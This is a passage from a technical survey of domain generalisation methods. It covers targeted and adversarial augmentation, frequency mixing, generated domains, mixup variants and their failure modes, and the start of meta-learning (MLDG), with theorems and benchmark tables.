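Gao and colleagues work this out for linear regression. Each domain has hidden attributes $\mu_{\text{robust}}$ (such as its habitat) and $\mu_{\text{spu}}$ (incidental details), drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$. Each example shows these attributes with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the label is

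$$y=\beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}}+\beta_{\text{robust}}^\top\mu_{\text{robust}}+\text{noise}.$$

The ratio $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$ measures how much domains differ compared with examples from the same domain. There are $p_{\text{robust}}$ robust dimensions and $p_{\text{spu}}$ spurious ones, which add up to $p_{\text{dom}}$. The model sees $D$ training domains and unlimited examples from each. Its excess risk is its expected squared error on new domains minus that of the best possible linear model, and all the results share the constant

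$$K=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

Theorem 1 covers training without augmentation. If there are fewer domains than domain-dependent dimensions, then on average

$$\text{excess risk}\;\ge\;K\Big(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\Big).$$

The proof uses the fact that the attributes of $D$ domains span only $D$ of the $p_{\text{dom}}$ possible directions. Training gives no information about the other directions, so the model puts no weight on them. On average, they account for a fraction $1-D/p_{\text{dom}}$ of the squared length of the true weight vector. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound, because with unlimited examples the model already ignores $x_{\text{noise}}$.

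Theorem 2 covers targeted augmentation. Suppose $\gamma^2>1$, and choose any $r$ between 0 and 1. If $D>2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$, then on average

$$\text{excess risk}\;\le\;K\left(\frac1D+\frac{2\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})\,(p_{\text{robust}}+2)}{D\,(1+\gamma^2r)^2}\right).$$

A larger $r$ tightens the bound but requires more domains. The number of spurious dimensions no longer appears in the bound because the model has stopped using them and now has to learn only about the robust ones. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/D$.

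Under domain-invariant augmentation, the expected excess risk is exactly $K$ for every $D$ (Theorem 4). The augmentation removes information about the habitat along with the trees, so adding more cameras does not reduce the risk.

The paper's simulations use $\gamma^2=10$, $p_{\text{robust}}=5$ and $p_{\text{spu}}=500$, so $p_{\text{dom}}=505$. With 200 domains and $r=0.2$, $\log(4\times200\times5)$ is about 8.294. The condition in Theorem 2 requires more than $2\times7\times8.294/0.8^2\approx181$ domains, so 200 are enough. In units of $K$, the excess risks are:

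| Training | Calculation | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, or generic | $1-200/505$ | At least 0.604 |
| Targeted | $\tfrac{1}{200}+\tfrac{2\times8.294\times7}{200\times(1+10\times0.2)^2}=0.005+0.0645$ | At most 0.070 |
| Domain-invariant | None needed | Exactly 1 |

Noise in the features adds $K/\gamma^2$, or 0.1 in these units, to the error of even the best possible model. The avoidable error is at least six times this amount without augmentation and less than this amount with targeted augmentation. The lower bound for the unaugmented model doesn't fall to 0.07 until there are about 470 domains, so here the right augmentation helps about as much as adding 270 cameras.

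The results followed the theory with 100,000 simulated examples. With only 5,000, however, generic augmentation helped because it kept the model from memorising individual examples. Even domain-invariant augmentation beat no augmentation when there were few domains, though it did worse than no augmentation when there were more. Real datasets are often closer to the 5,000-example case.

### Cameras, hospitals and microphones

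For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out each animal with a mask and pasted it onto an empty training scene from a camera that had also photographed that species. This changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. For Camelyon17, they converted each tissue image into the colour space of the two dyes that pathologists use, randomly scaled and shifted the amount of each dye, and converted the image back. This varies the stain without changing the shapes of the cells, which matters because hospitals also differ in how advanced their patients' cancers are.

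They also assembled a third dataset, BirdCalls, with 4,897 five-second recordings of 31 bird species from the Amazon, Hawaii and the north-eastern United States. The model is trained on recordings from nine microphones and tested on recordings from three others. Background insect sounds help to identify the bird because they indicate the region, but hiss and volume settings don't help. The targeted augmentation pastes a bird's call onto a birdless recording from the same region and varies the colours of the spectrogram (an image of the sound) to imitate different volume settings.

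Scores on new domains were as follows, with accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1 for the other two:

| Dataset | No augmentation | Best baseline | Targeted | Pasting onto any background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 33.3 | 36.5 | 34.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.2 | 75.3 | 90.5 | Not applicable |
| BirdCalls | 27.8 | 31.8 | 37.8 | 33.7 |

The baselines included generic augmentations and several methods for learning domain-invariant features. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard image edits, was the strongest baseline on both image datasets. The team gave every method ten tuning runs and chose settings on a separate set of cameras, a separate hospital or held-out clips from the training microphones, so they did not use oracle selection.

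On iWildCam, a model's score on familiar cameras usually predicts its score on new ones, and generic augmentations raised both together. Pasting animals raised the score on new cameras by more than this relation predicts, so it made the model more robust as well as generally better.

The 15-point gain on Camelyon17 is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Plain training did worse here than in the earlier experiments on this dataset, so part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline. Still, the result varied less than the baselines over 20 training runs. Stain colour could plausibly explain why plain training generalises poorly, since a simple colour threshold partly separates tumour from healthy tissue in the training hospitals.

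The last column comes from an experiment in which Gao and colleagues did not preserve the habitat. Pasting animals onto any background lowered the score by 1.8 points, and pasting bird calls onto recordings from any region lowered it by 4.1, which supports preserving the habitat. But these versions still beat no augmentation by 4.5 and 5.9 points, and they also beat the best baseline. Most of the gain therefore came simply from changing the backgrounds. The drop is smaller than Theorem 4 suggests, perhaps because the program edited only some of the images, so the model could still learn about habitats from the rest.

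Gains were smaller for CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions. Targeted augmentation raised its accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1% and its score on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5. CLIP without targeted augmentation already did better on both datasets than the smaller networks with it.

### The knowledge that targeting requires

These edits require someone to know which features are spurious. The dye adjustment depends on knowing how pathologists stain tissue, and the pasting depends on knowing that habitat matters and trees don't. Pasting also requires masks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* that such methods don't transfer to datasets without masks or with other kinds of shift.

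The knowledge can be rough. Gao and colleagues had no habitat map, so they used shared species as a substitute. When they instead pasted animals only within the same country, using approximate coordinates for about half the cameras, the score was 36.7, almost the same as before.

Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on where the model is expected to be used. Habitat helps a model identify animals photographed in the wild but would mislead it in a zoo. Gao and colleagues accept this risk because they want good average performance on realistic new cameras, and making the model robust to unlikely cases, such as an elephant in Guatemala, would reduce that performance.

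*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar condition through causal analysis. In its setting, a hidden cause affects both the input and the label, so ordinary regression assigns an effect to features that have none. If edits leave the true relation between input and label unchanged, the edited data have the same distribution as data from an experiment that intervened on the inputs.

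For a linear model with normally distributed variables, they prove that such edits never increase the error in the estimated effect. The edits reduce it only if they perturb the features that the hidden cause has made misleading. This guarantee doesn't cover randomising the habitat, because the label depends on the habitat. So an engineer who knows only that an edit is safe can apply it freely, but can't be sure it will help.

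Adversarial augmentation uses the edit that is hardest for the current model instead of a random one. Akbar and colleagues analyse a version that trains against the worst edit within a permitted set. In their linear model, this version reduces the error further, but again only if the edits change misleading features.

### Rejecting edits that go too far

One way to need less expertise is to apply strong edits of every kind and discard those that ruin the image. Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues, in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (2024), make two versions of each training image. The weak version has a flip, a crop and a slight change of colour. The strong version adds a random rotation, shift, change of contrast or similar edit over a wider range than usual. Two networks then score each version $\tilde x$: the current classifier $f_\theta$ and a slowly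 moving average of its past weights, $f_{\tilde\theta}$. The reward is

$$R(\tilde x,y)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\,\ell(f_{\tilde\theta}(\tilde x),y),$$

and training uses the strong version if its reward is at least as high. The aim is to pick images that are difficult for the current network but still recognisable to the more stable one.

The method's average accuracy over PACS and four other image datasets was:

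| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak edits only | 64.2% |
| Strong edits, none rejected | 65.0% |
| Strong edits with rejection | 65.2% |
| The same, predicting with the averaged weights | 67.0% |

Rejection itself added 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance with three runs per method. Weight averaging, which is not augmentation, added nine times as much. Rejection did help on familiar domains, raising the average from 84.0% to 84.5%.

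The rule cannot distinguish spurious features from useful ones. If both networks have the same loss $\ell$ on an image, the reward is $(1-2\lambda)\ell$, so when $\lambda$ is above one half the method rejects whichever version of the image has the higher loss. Removing a misleading background that both networks rely on raises the loss for both, as does destroying the animal.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also tried a reward closer to targeting, which favoured edits that made the domain hard to recognise but left the label easy to recognise. This scored 81.8% on PACS, below the 84.2% of weak edits alone. They attribute the lower score to the difficulty of balancing the two goals, since recognising a domain is much easier than recognising an object.

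### Mixing frequencies where the model is sensitive

Another approach uses the model's own gradients to decide what to change. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. The amplitude of each wave gives its strength, and the phase gives its position. Phase carries most of the outlines of objects, while amplitude carries much of the overall colour and texture. Combining the phase of one image with the amplitude of another therefore changes the first image's style and roughly preserves its content.

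Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, adjust this mixing for every frequency $(u,v)$:

1. Compute how strongly the loss depends on each amplitude of the source image $x_1$, which is $G(u,v)=\big|\partial\ell/\partial A_1(u,v)\big|$.
2. Rescale $G$ to a mixing weight $w(u,v)$ between 0 and 1, with larger weights where the model is more sensitive.
3. Mix in the amplitudes of an image $x_2$ from another domain, $A_{\text{mix}}=(1-w)A_1+wA_2$.
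4. Rebuild the image with the phase of $x_1$, then blend in some of the original pixels of both images to restore fine detail.

The same team's earlier version, in the paper quoted above on masks, mixed the amplitudes with random strength. The newer version is meant to disturb the frequencies the model relies on most, without anyone having to specify them.

Its scores are higher than those of the hand-designed augmentations, but the comparison isn't even:

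| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's targeted augmentations | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |
| D-GAP's training procedure without augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 |
| Fixed mixing of low frequencies | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 |
| D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 |

D-GAP takes $x_2$ from unlabelled images of the target domain, so it is a domain adaptation method. On Camelyon17, its training procedure alone beats the dye adjustment. Most of the remaining gain comes from mixing frequencies itself. Using gradients to choose the frequencies adds 0.3 to 2.3 points over a fixed choice, and makes each training step take nearly four times as long as in plain ERM.

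A model can be sensitive to a frequency because that frequency carries information about the animal or about the camera. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and test it by comparing the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive in different images. On a dataset of galaxies from two telescopes, the top tenth of frequencies overlapped by 0.555 for images of different classes from the same telescope, and by 0.545 for images of the same class from different telescopes. This difference of 0.01 is weak evidence that sensitivity identifies the domain. The difference was somewhat larger, 0.304 against 0.277, on photographs and drawings of household objects.

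### Asking an image generator for new domains

Image generators can change far more than colour or background. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, use one to invent styles. For each class, their method first learns a vector that replaces the class name in the prompt "a photo of a ...", so that the generator reproduces the source images of that class. It then learns a second vector for the style, using a training objective that penalises resemblance to styles already on a list and rewards images that still match their class. The method adds each new style to the list and repeats the process. The classifier trains on the source images and the generated ones.

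With several source domains, this method averaged 69.6% over five datasets, against 68.3% for the best rival and 63.9% for ERM. Its largest lead was on DomainNet, whose domains are styles such as sketches and paintings. On TerraIncognita, whose domains are camera-trap locations, it scored 54.3%, well above ERM's 46.1% but below the best rival's 55.4%, though the gap to the rival is within the noise. The method's clear advantage is therefore on changes of style.

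The experiments with a single source domain give a better idea of where the gains come from. When trained only on the sketches in PACS, the classifier scored 27.5% on photos, paintings and cartoons. Adding images generated from the prompt "a photo of a" and the class name raised this to 66.9%, before the method had learned any style. These generated images were photographs, which were one of the three targets. When the source was art paintings, the same step raised the score only from 58.6% to 59.2%.

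The learned styles do help. Averaged over the four possible sources, accuracy on PACS rose from 46.6% to 58.8% with plain prompts, to 66.3% with learned class vectors and a few hand-named styles, and to 72.7% with the learned styles. But the generator's huge training set probably includes sketches, cartoons and photographs of dogs and guitars, in which case the target domain is new to the classifier but not to the system as a whole.

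Schwonberg and Gottschalk make a similar objection to methods that train on simulated street scenes and borrow styles from real photographs. They consider this sensible in practice but argue that it avoids the actual problem by using substitutes for the real-world target. That may not matter to someone who just needs a working model, but it means that a generator's success on well-known styles is little evidence of how it will perform on a new kind of microscope whose images weren't in its training data.

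### Augmentations that undo one another

All these methods assume that variety accumulates, so that a model trained on many edits becomes robust to all of them. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, found that one edit can overwrite what the model learned from another. They trained a network on handwritten digits rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, trained it further on digits at a second angle, and then tested it again on the first:

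| Difference between the two angles | Accuracy on the first angle | Share of conflicting gradient signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98.7% | 0.26 |
| 20° | 96.5% | 0.29 |
| 40° | 79.7% | 0.32 |
| 60° | 53.2% | 0.34 |
| 90° | 25.2% | 0.34 |

The last column measures how often the two sets of digits pull a parameter in opposite directions. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the loss on the two sets and there are $d$ parameters, it is

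$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(g_{1,i})\neq\mathrm{sign}(g_{2,i})\big],$$

averaged over ten batches. It rises along with the forgetting, but it levels off after 60 degrees while accuracy keeps falling, so it can't be the whole explanation. The experiment is also harsher than ordinary training, which mixes different edits throughout instead of finishing one before starting the next.

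Random augmentation can still lower performance in ordinary use. On Office-Home, a dataset of household objects in four styles, a network trained on photographs without augmentation scored 53.9% on the other styles, while one trained with RandAugment scored 50.0%. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, RandAugment lowered the score from 76.9% to 72.4%.

Cho and Chunara limit the forgetting by saving a copy of the weights at regular intervals. At the next interval, they find the 80% of parameters that have changed most since the copy and replace each with the average of its old and new values. On PACS, with photos as the only source, RandAugment alone scored 49.5%. Replaying stored examples of earlier edits raised this to 52.2%, and averaging the weights raised it to 58.4%. On Office-Home and VLCS, averaging turned the losses into gains, with scores of 59.5% and 78.2%.

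Replaying old examples directly targets forgetting, so its 2.8-point gain is the better evidence that forgetting was part of the problem. The larger gain from averaging weights is harder to attribute, because averaging also produced most of the improvement for Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, who weren't trying to prevent forgetting.

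## Mixup: training on blends of examples and domains

Mixup takes a weighted average of two training examples, averages their labels in the same proportion, and trains the model on the result. It doesn't require knowing which changes preserve the label, as safe image editing does. It works on any data stored as numbers, including images, sound and tables, and several methods for domain generalisation build on it.

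### The formula and the case for it

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training examples at random and blend them with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Before blending, each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for each of the others. Suppose an image with two pixels, $(0.2, 0.8)$, shows a dog and has the label $(1,0)$, while $(0.6, 0.4)$ shows a cat and has the label $(0,1)$. With $\lambda=0.75$, the blend is the image $(0.3, 0.7)$ with the label $(0.75, 0.25)$, meaning three quarters dog and one quarter cat.

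The weight is drawn afresh from $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$, a distribution symmetric around one half. At $\alpha=1$ every weight is equally likely. Smaller values of $\alpha$ make most weights close to 0 or 1, so most blends look almost like one of their parents, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 mixup becomes ERM. Large values make most blends a nearly even mix of both parents. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 improved performance, while large values caused underfitting.

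ERM measures a model's error only on the training examples, which a large network can memorise. Its predictions between those examples can then swing wildly. Mixup adds training targets between the examples. For example, an image blended from one quarter cat photo and three quarters dog photo gets the label one quarter cat, three quarters dog. This trains the model to change its predictions linearly between examples, which is about the simplest way they could change. Zhang and colleagues argue that this linearity reduces unwanted swings when the model predicts outside its training examples.

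Mixup works well on familiar kinds of data. It cut one network's error from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. It also makes memorising harder. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 80% of the labels in the simpler CIFAR-10 with random ones, the final error was 73.9% with ERM and 30.9% with mixup. However, mixup made a small network for recognising spoken commands slightly worse, although it improved a larger one.

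None of these experiments tested mixup on an unseen domain, where there is reason to expect less from it. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) rewrites mixup as ordinary training on transformed examples with random noise added. The transformation pulls every example towards the dataset average, by a quarter of the distance when $\alpha=1$. Mixup thus draws the training data together, unlike randomising a simulator, which spreads them out.

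### Versions for several domains

Plain mixup also does little to stop a model from using a spurious feature. In linear regression it does nothing at all. Let $x$ be such a feature and $y$ the label. If the two parents are independent draws, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde x,\tilde y)=\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\tilde x)=\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(x),\qquad \kappa=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big].$$

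The slope of the regression line is the covariance divided by the variance, so $\kappa$ cancels and the slope stays the same. Blending preserves the relation between the feature and the label because it changes both by the same proportion.

**Inter-domain mixup** blends examples from different source domains. *Heterogeneous Domain Generalization via Domain Mixup* (2020) mixes examples from two domains or from all of them at once, and *Dynamic Domain Generalization* (2022) treats each blend as a new domain. The blending is meant to fill the gaps between the sources so that the model relies less on any one source's style. But the labels are blended in the same proportion as the images. If most of the photos show dogs and most of the sketches show guitars, an image that is half photo and half sketch will usually be labelled half dog and half guitar, so style still predicts the label.

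*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces **LISA**, which chooses which examples to blend in order to break this relation. It blends either examples with the same label from different domains or examples with different labels from the same domain.

The LISA paper's version of Colored MNIST shows how the rules work. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, and colour agrees with the class for 80% of the training images. When LISA blends a red 3 with a green 3, it mixes the colours but keeps the label. If red is coded as $+1$ and green as $-1$, the blended colour is $2\lambda-1$ or its negative. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is distributed symmetrically around one half, so the blended colour has the same distribution for both classes and carries no information about the label. When LISA blends a red 3 with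 a red 8, the labels are mixed while the colour stays red, so colour again can't predict the label.

Yao and colleagues fitted a second classifier to guess a digit's colour from each trained model's outputs, to test whether the model had stopped using colour. The classifier was right 83% of the time for ERM, 92% for plain mixup and 58% for LISA.

Part of LISA's advantage comes from balance. It draws a batch from every combination of colour and class, so rare combinations count for more than they do in ERM. On test images with the colours reversed, accuracy on the worst combination was 0% for ERM, 3.1% for plain mixup, 71.8% for mixup with extra weight on rare combinations, and 73.3% for LISA. The pairing rules themselves therefore added about 1.5 points. (A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the best achievable accuracy is about 75%.)

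Zhang and colleagues found that blending only examples with the same label didn't bring mixup's usual gains. Consistent with this, Yao and colleagues found that plain mixup beat LISA on data without spurious correlations. Plain mixup reduces memorisation in general, while LISA is useful when a feature of the domain is misleading.

**MixStyle** blends the style of two images and leaves the labels alone. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, start from a finding about convolutional networks, which process an image through a series of layers. In the early layers, each channel (a grid of responses to one kind of pattern) has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that mostly reflect colour, contrast and texture. The arrangement of high and low responses within the grid reflects what the image shows. For an image with features $x$ and a partner with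 features $x'$, MixStyle computes

$$\big(\lambda\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(x')\big)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\lambda\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\mu(x').$$

Suppose a channel has the responses 1 and 3, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. Averaging these statistics with those of a partner image, whose mean is 6 and standard deviation is 3, gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the responses become 2 and 6. The second response is still higher than the first, but the level and contrast have changed. The image keeps its own label.

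On PACS, Zhou and colleagues report these accuracies on held-out styles:

| Training | Average of four styles | Sketches held out |
|---|---|---|
| No blending | 79.5% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 78.5% | 66.6% |
| CutMix | 76.8% | 65.3% |
| MixStyle, random partners | 82.8% | 73.8% |
| MixStyle, partners from another domain | 83.7% | 75.9% |

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and blends the labels by area. Both CutMix and mixup scored below ordinary training, possibly because such blends can distort useful features as well as spurious ones, as Gao and colleagues observe. MixStyle scored 80.4% when it mixed styles only within the same domain, so most of its gain depends on mixing styles from different domains.

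The network must also keep style and content separate at the layer where the blending happens. Zhou and colleagues normally applied MixStyle after each of the first three of the network's four blocks. When they also applied it after the last block, where channel averages help determine the predicted class, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.6%, lower than with no blending.

### Where a blend can land

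Each pixel value in a mixup image lies between the values of the corresponding pixels in its two parents. If all the source hospitals produce pale slides, no blend of them is as dark as the slides of a hospital that stains heavily. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (Baena, Drumetz and Gripon, 2022) analyses the case where the input is a single number. Between the smallest and largest training inputs, the best model under mixup predicts an average of the labels of all blends that land on a given point. Outside that range there are no blends, so the training objective does not constrain the model.

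Mixup can fail to reproduce a target domain even when the target seems to lie between the sources. In Rotated MNIST, for example, averaging the pixels of a 7 at 0 degrees and a 7 at 30 degrees produces two faint, overlapping 7s rather than one 7 at 15 degrees. Rotating a 7 to 15 degrees moves its strokes into pixels that may be blank in both source images, and the average of two blank pixels is blank.

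MixStyle looks like an exception, because it raised accuracy on sketches by nearly seven points without training on any, and the style of a sketch is probably not a blend of photos, paintings and cartoons. The network probably learned to pay less attention to style. If a model ignores a feature, the target's value of that feature can lie outside the training range without affecting the prediction. Zhou and colleagues got 82.1% when they replaced an image's style completely with its partner's, almost as much as the 82.8% from blending the two, so the benefit came mainly from pairing the content of one image with the style of another, with little added by intermediate styles. LISA's pairing of same-label examples also works by making a feature uninformative. Blending can't overcome the limit in this way for features that the model needs, such as the shape of a rotated digit.

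### Blends with the wrong label

Even inside the range of the data, a blend's label can contradict the real examples. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, call this manifold intrusion. The manifold is the set of valid inputs, such as all images that look like handwritten digits, and a blend intrudes when it falls on a real example with a different label. In one of their cases, an equal blend of a 1 and a 5 looks like an 8, but mixup labels it half 1 and half 5. No model can fit both that label and the real 8s, so it underfits.

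Suppose there are three classes on a line, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. An equal blend of A and C lands exactly on B with a label that gives B no weight. The damage is easy to compute if the classes are equally common and $\lambda$ is uniform. Between 0 and 1 there are blends of A with B and blends of A with C. The latter spread over twice the distance, so they are half as common at any given point, and the best prediction at $x$ is

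$$\tfrac23\big[(1-x)A+xB\big]+\tfrac13\Big[\big(1-\tfrac{x}{2}\big)A+\tfrac{x}{2}C\Big].$$

B has the largest weight only when $x>2/3$. Without the blends of A and C, the boundary would be at $1/2$, halfway between the two classes. The boundary on the other side of B moves inward by the same amount, so the region that the model assigns to B shrinks by a third.

In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) looked for datasets where mixup does harm. One is a standard test with a small ring of points from one class inside a large ring from another. A blend of two points on opposite sides of the outer ring lands in the middle, near the wrong class. Mixup reduced accuracy on this test by about 14 percentage points, though the reduction varied widely between runs. On their own synthetic dataset, called two-circle, it reduced accuracy by 33.6 percentage points. They also list five real datasets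 where it reduced accuracy by 7.6 to 12.4 percentage points. These datasets have few input features and were selected because mixup fails on them, so the results show how bad the problem can get but not how often it occurs.

The outer ring also shows that LISA's rule for same-label pairs offers no protection against intrusion, because both parents there have the same label.

Intrusion, where a blend of two examples lands on a third class, is not inevitable. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs an example in which the best model under mixup misfits the original data, but also proves that under mild conditions on the data, mixup minimises the ordinary training error. A blend of two images can avoid a third class far more easily than a blend of two points on a line, because an image has thousands of pixels.

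There are two main ways to repair the problem. Sohn and colleagues keep the blend and change its label. They estimate the distribution $p_c(x)$ of each class $c$ and give the blend the label

$$\tilde y_c=\frac{p_c(\tilde x)}{\sum_{c'}p_{c'}(\tilde x)},$$

which for an equal blend of A and C would be almost entirely B. This depends on a good estimate of each class's distribution, which is easier to get for a table with a few columns than for images.

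Baena and colleagues instead give less weight to blends of distant examples, or leave them out, since a long line between two points is more likely to cross another class. This improved accuracy on standard image benchmarks, but it is poorly suited to domain generalisation. Examples from different domains are often far apart, so avoiding distant pairs may discard most of the blends between domains.

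### Training for too long

A blend's label can be wrong even when no third class is involved. If the inputs are $-1$, 0 and 1 and the label is $y=x^2$, an equal blend of $-1$ and 1 has input 0 and label 1, but the correct label is 0. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) works through this case for a model of the form $b+wx^2$. Setting $b=0$ and $w=1$ fits the real data perfectly, but mixup moves the model away from these values because the blended labels are on average $2/9$ too high when the mixing weight is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Some blends get wrong labels in this way whenever the true relation is curved.

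According to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, such errors act as label noise, and the harm depends on how long training lasts. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 passes through the data, without other augmentation. The mixup model's test error fell at first but began to rise after about 200 passes, while the ERM model's test error kept falling. The rise began sooner with less training data and later with random crops and flips.

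Their explanation is that a network learns the broad pattern in its data first and the noise later. They prove a version of this for a regression model. In the simplest case, the main part of their bound on the excess error after training for a time $t$ has the form

$$a\,e^{-2kt}+b\,\big(1-e^{-kt}\big)^2,$$

where $k$ is the speed of learning, $a$ reflects how far the model has to go to reach the right answer, and $b$ reflects the noise in the blended labels. The expression starts at $a$, ends at $b$ and dips to $ab/(a+b)$ in between, which is lower than either. So the best time to stop is before training has finished.

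The remedy is to use mixup early in training and then switch to ERM. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, a well-timed switch prevented the rise in error. Switching too early lost some of mixup's benefit, and switching too late left the noise in the model. In domain generalisation, the switching time is another hyperparameter to choose without target data, and the best time for the source domains may not be the best for an unseen one.

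### Reading blended sentences

Mixup for text blends embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent sentences. People cannot read these blends, so intrusions are harder to spot than in images, where they are often visible. To inspect the blends, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *inversedMixup*, trained a small adaptor that converts a classifier's embeddings into input for a large language model, which then writes out a matching sentence.

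In one case, Kong and colleagues blended a question asking what the Milky Way is, labelled "description", with one asking what year Mercury was discovered, labelled "numeric". The language model turned the blend into a question about the name of a planet, which belongs to a third category, "entity". They found that this kind of intrusion was widespread at every blending ratio they tried. In a sample of 100 generated sentences, it was more common when the two original sentences had similar weights.

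Their definition is broader than that of Guo and colleagues because it includes sentences that belong entirely to one parent's class, even though the blended label is split between two. A language model that has to write one coherent sentence will often produce one like this, since few questions are half about a place and half about a number. The sentence is also only a reconstruction, which the classifier in ordinary text mixup never sees. Sentences that belong to a third class are stronger evidence of a problem with mixup itself.

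The proposed repair trains the classifier on the written-out sentences and has the language model assign each one a single label. With the blending ratio held fixed, these labels gave better results than blended labels at every ratio. Accuracy on three text datasets was:

| Training data | No augmentation | Plain mixup | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, one example per class | 47.7% | 51.6% | 54.9% |
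| Yahoo, all examples | 69.1% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| TREC, all examples | 96.0% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| AG News, all examples | 90.0% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

Plain mixup improved results when labels were scarce and slightly worsened them otherwise. The fix recovered most or all of the loss, though part of its gain may come from information about the categories already in the language model. All the test sentences came from the same datasets as the training sentences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fix helps on a new domain.

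### Results on real unseen domains

Yao and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets from WILDS and on MetaShift, which tests whether a classifier recognises objects against new backgrounds:

| Dataset | New domain | ERM | Plain mixup | Inter-domain mixup | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 70.3 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 77.1 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years | 32.3 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
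| RxRx1 (cells under a microscope) | Experimental batch | 29.9 | 26.5 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | Reviewer | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| MetaShift | Background | 52.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 54.2 |

The scores are average accuracy for Camelyon17 and RxRx1, worst-group accuracy for FMoW and MetaShift, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile for Amazon.

Plain mixup gained about two points on FMoW but lost 3.4 on RxRx1, where the standard deviation between runs was only about half a point. In RxRx1, the model must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received. With so many similar classes, a blend of two treatments might easily resemble a third, but nobody has shown that this caused the loss. The loss may not come from averaging pixels, because the "plain mixup" in this comparison used the same kind of blend as LISA on each dataset, which for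 images could be CutMix.

LISA scored highest on all five datasets, and on MetaShift its lead over ERM grew from 1.2 to 4.3 points as the test backgrounds became less like the training ones. Why it works is less clear. On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, Yao and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the domains and blending any two examples with the same label. On Camelyon17, random partners often come from different hospitals anyway, but even blends within a single hospital and class scored 75.5%. This is hardly distinguishable from LISA's 77.1%, given how much scores on that dataset vary between runs. Most of the gain there may come from keeping the label fixed while blending, and little from mixing hospitals.

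## Meta-learning: rehearsing the shift during training

Image edits and blends add variation to the training data, whereas meta-learning leaves the data unchanged and simulates the shift by holding out some source domains at each training step. This can reveal which features are spurious if the source domains differ in ways that expose them.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, usually trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few labelled examples. In *Learning to Generalize*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) proposed meta-learning domain generalisation (MLDG), a version that needs no examples from the target domain.

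### One step of MLDG

MLDG trains a single model with parameters $\theta$. Each training step has five parts:

1. Split the source domains at random into a meta-train group and a meta-test group.
2. Compute the average loss $F(\theta)$ on the meta-train group, and its gradient $\nabla F(\theta)$.
3. Take a virtual step to $\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the length of the step.
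4. Compute the average loss $G(\theta')$ on the meta-test group.
5. Go back to $\theta$ and change it so as to reduce both losses together.

The objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta\; F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the meta-test loss counts. With photos and paintings in the meta-train group and cartoons in the meta-test group, the second term is small only if a step that helps on the first two leaves the model accurate on cartoons.

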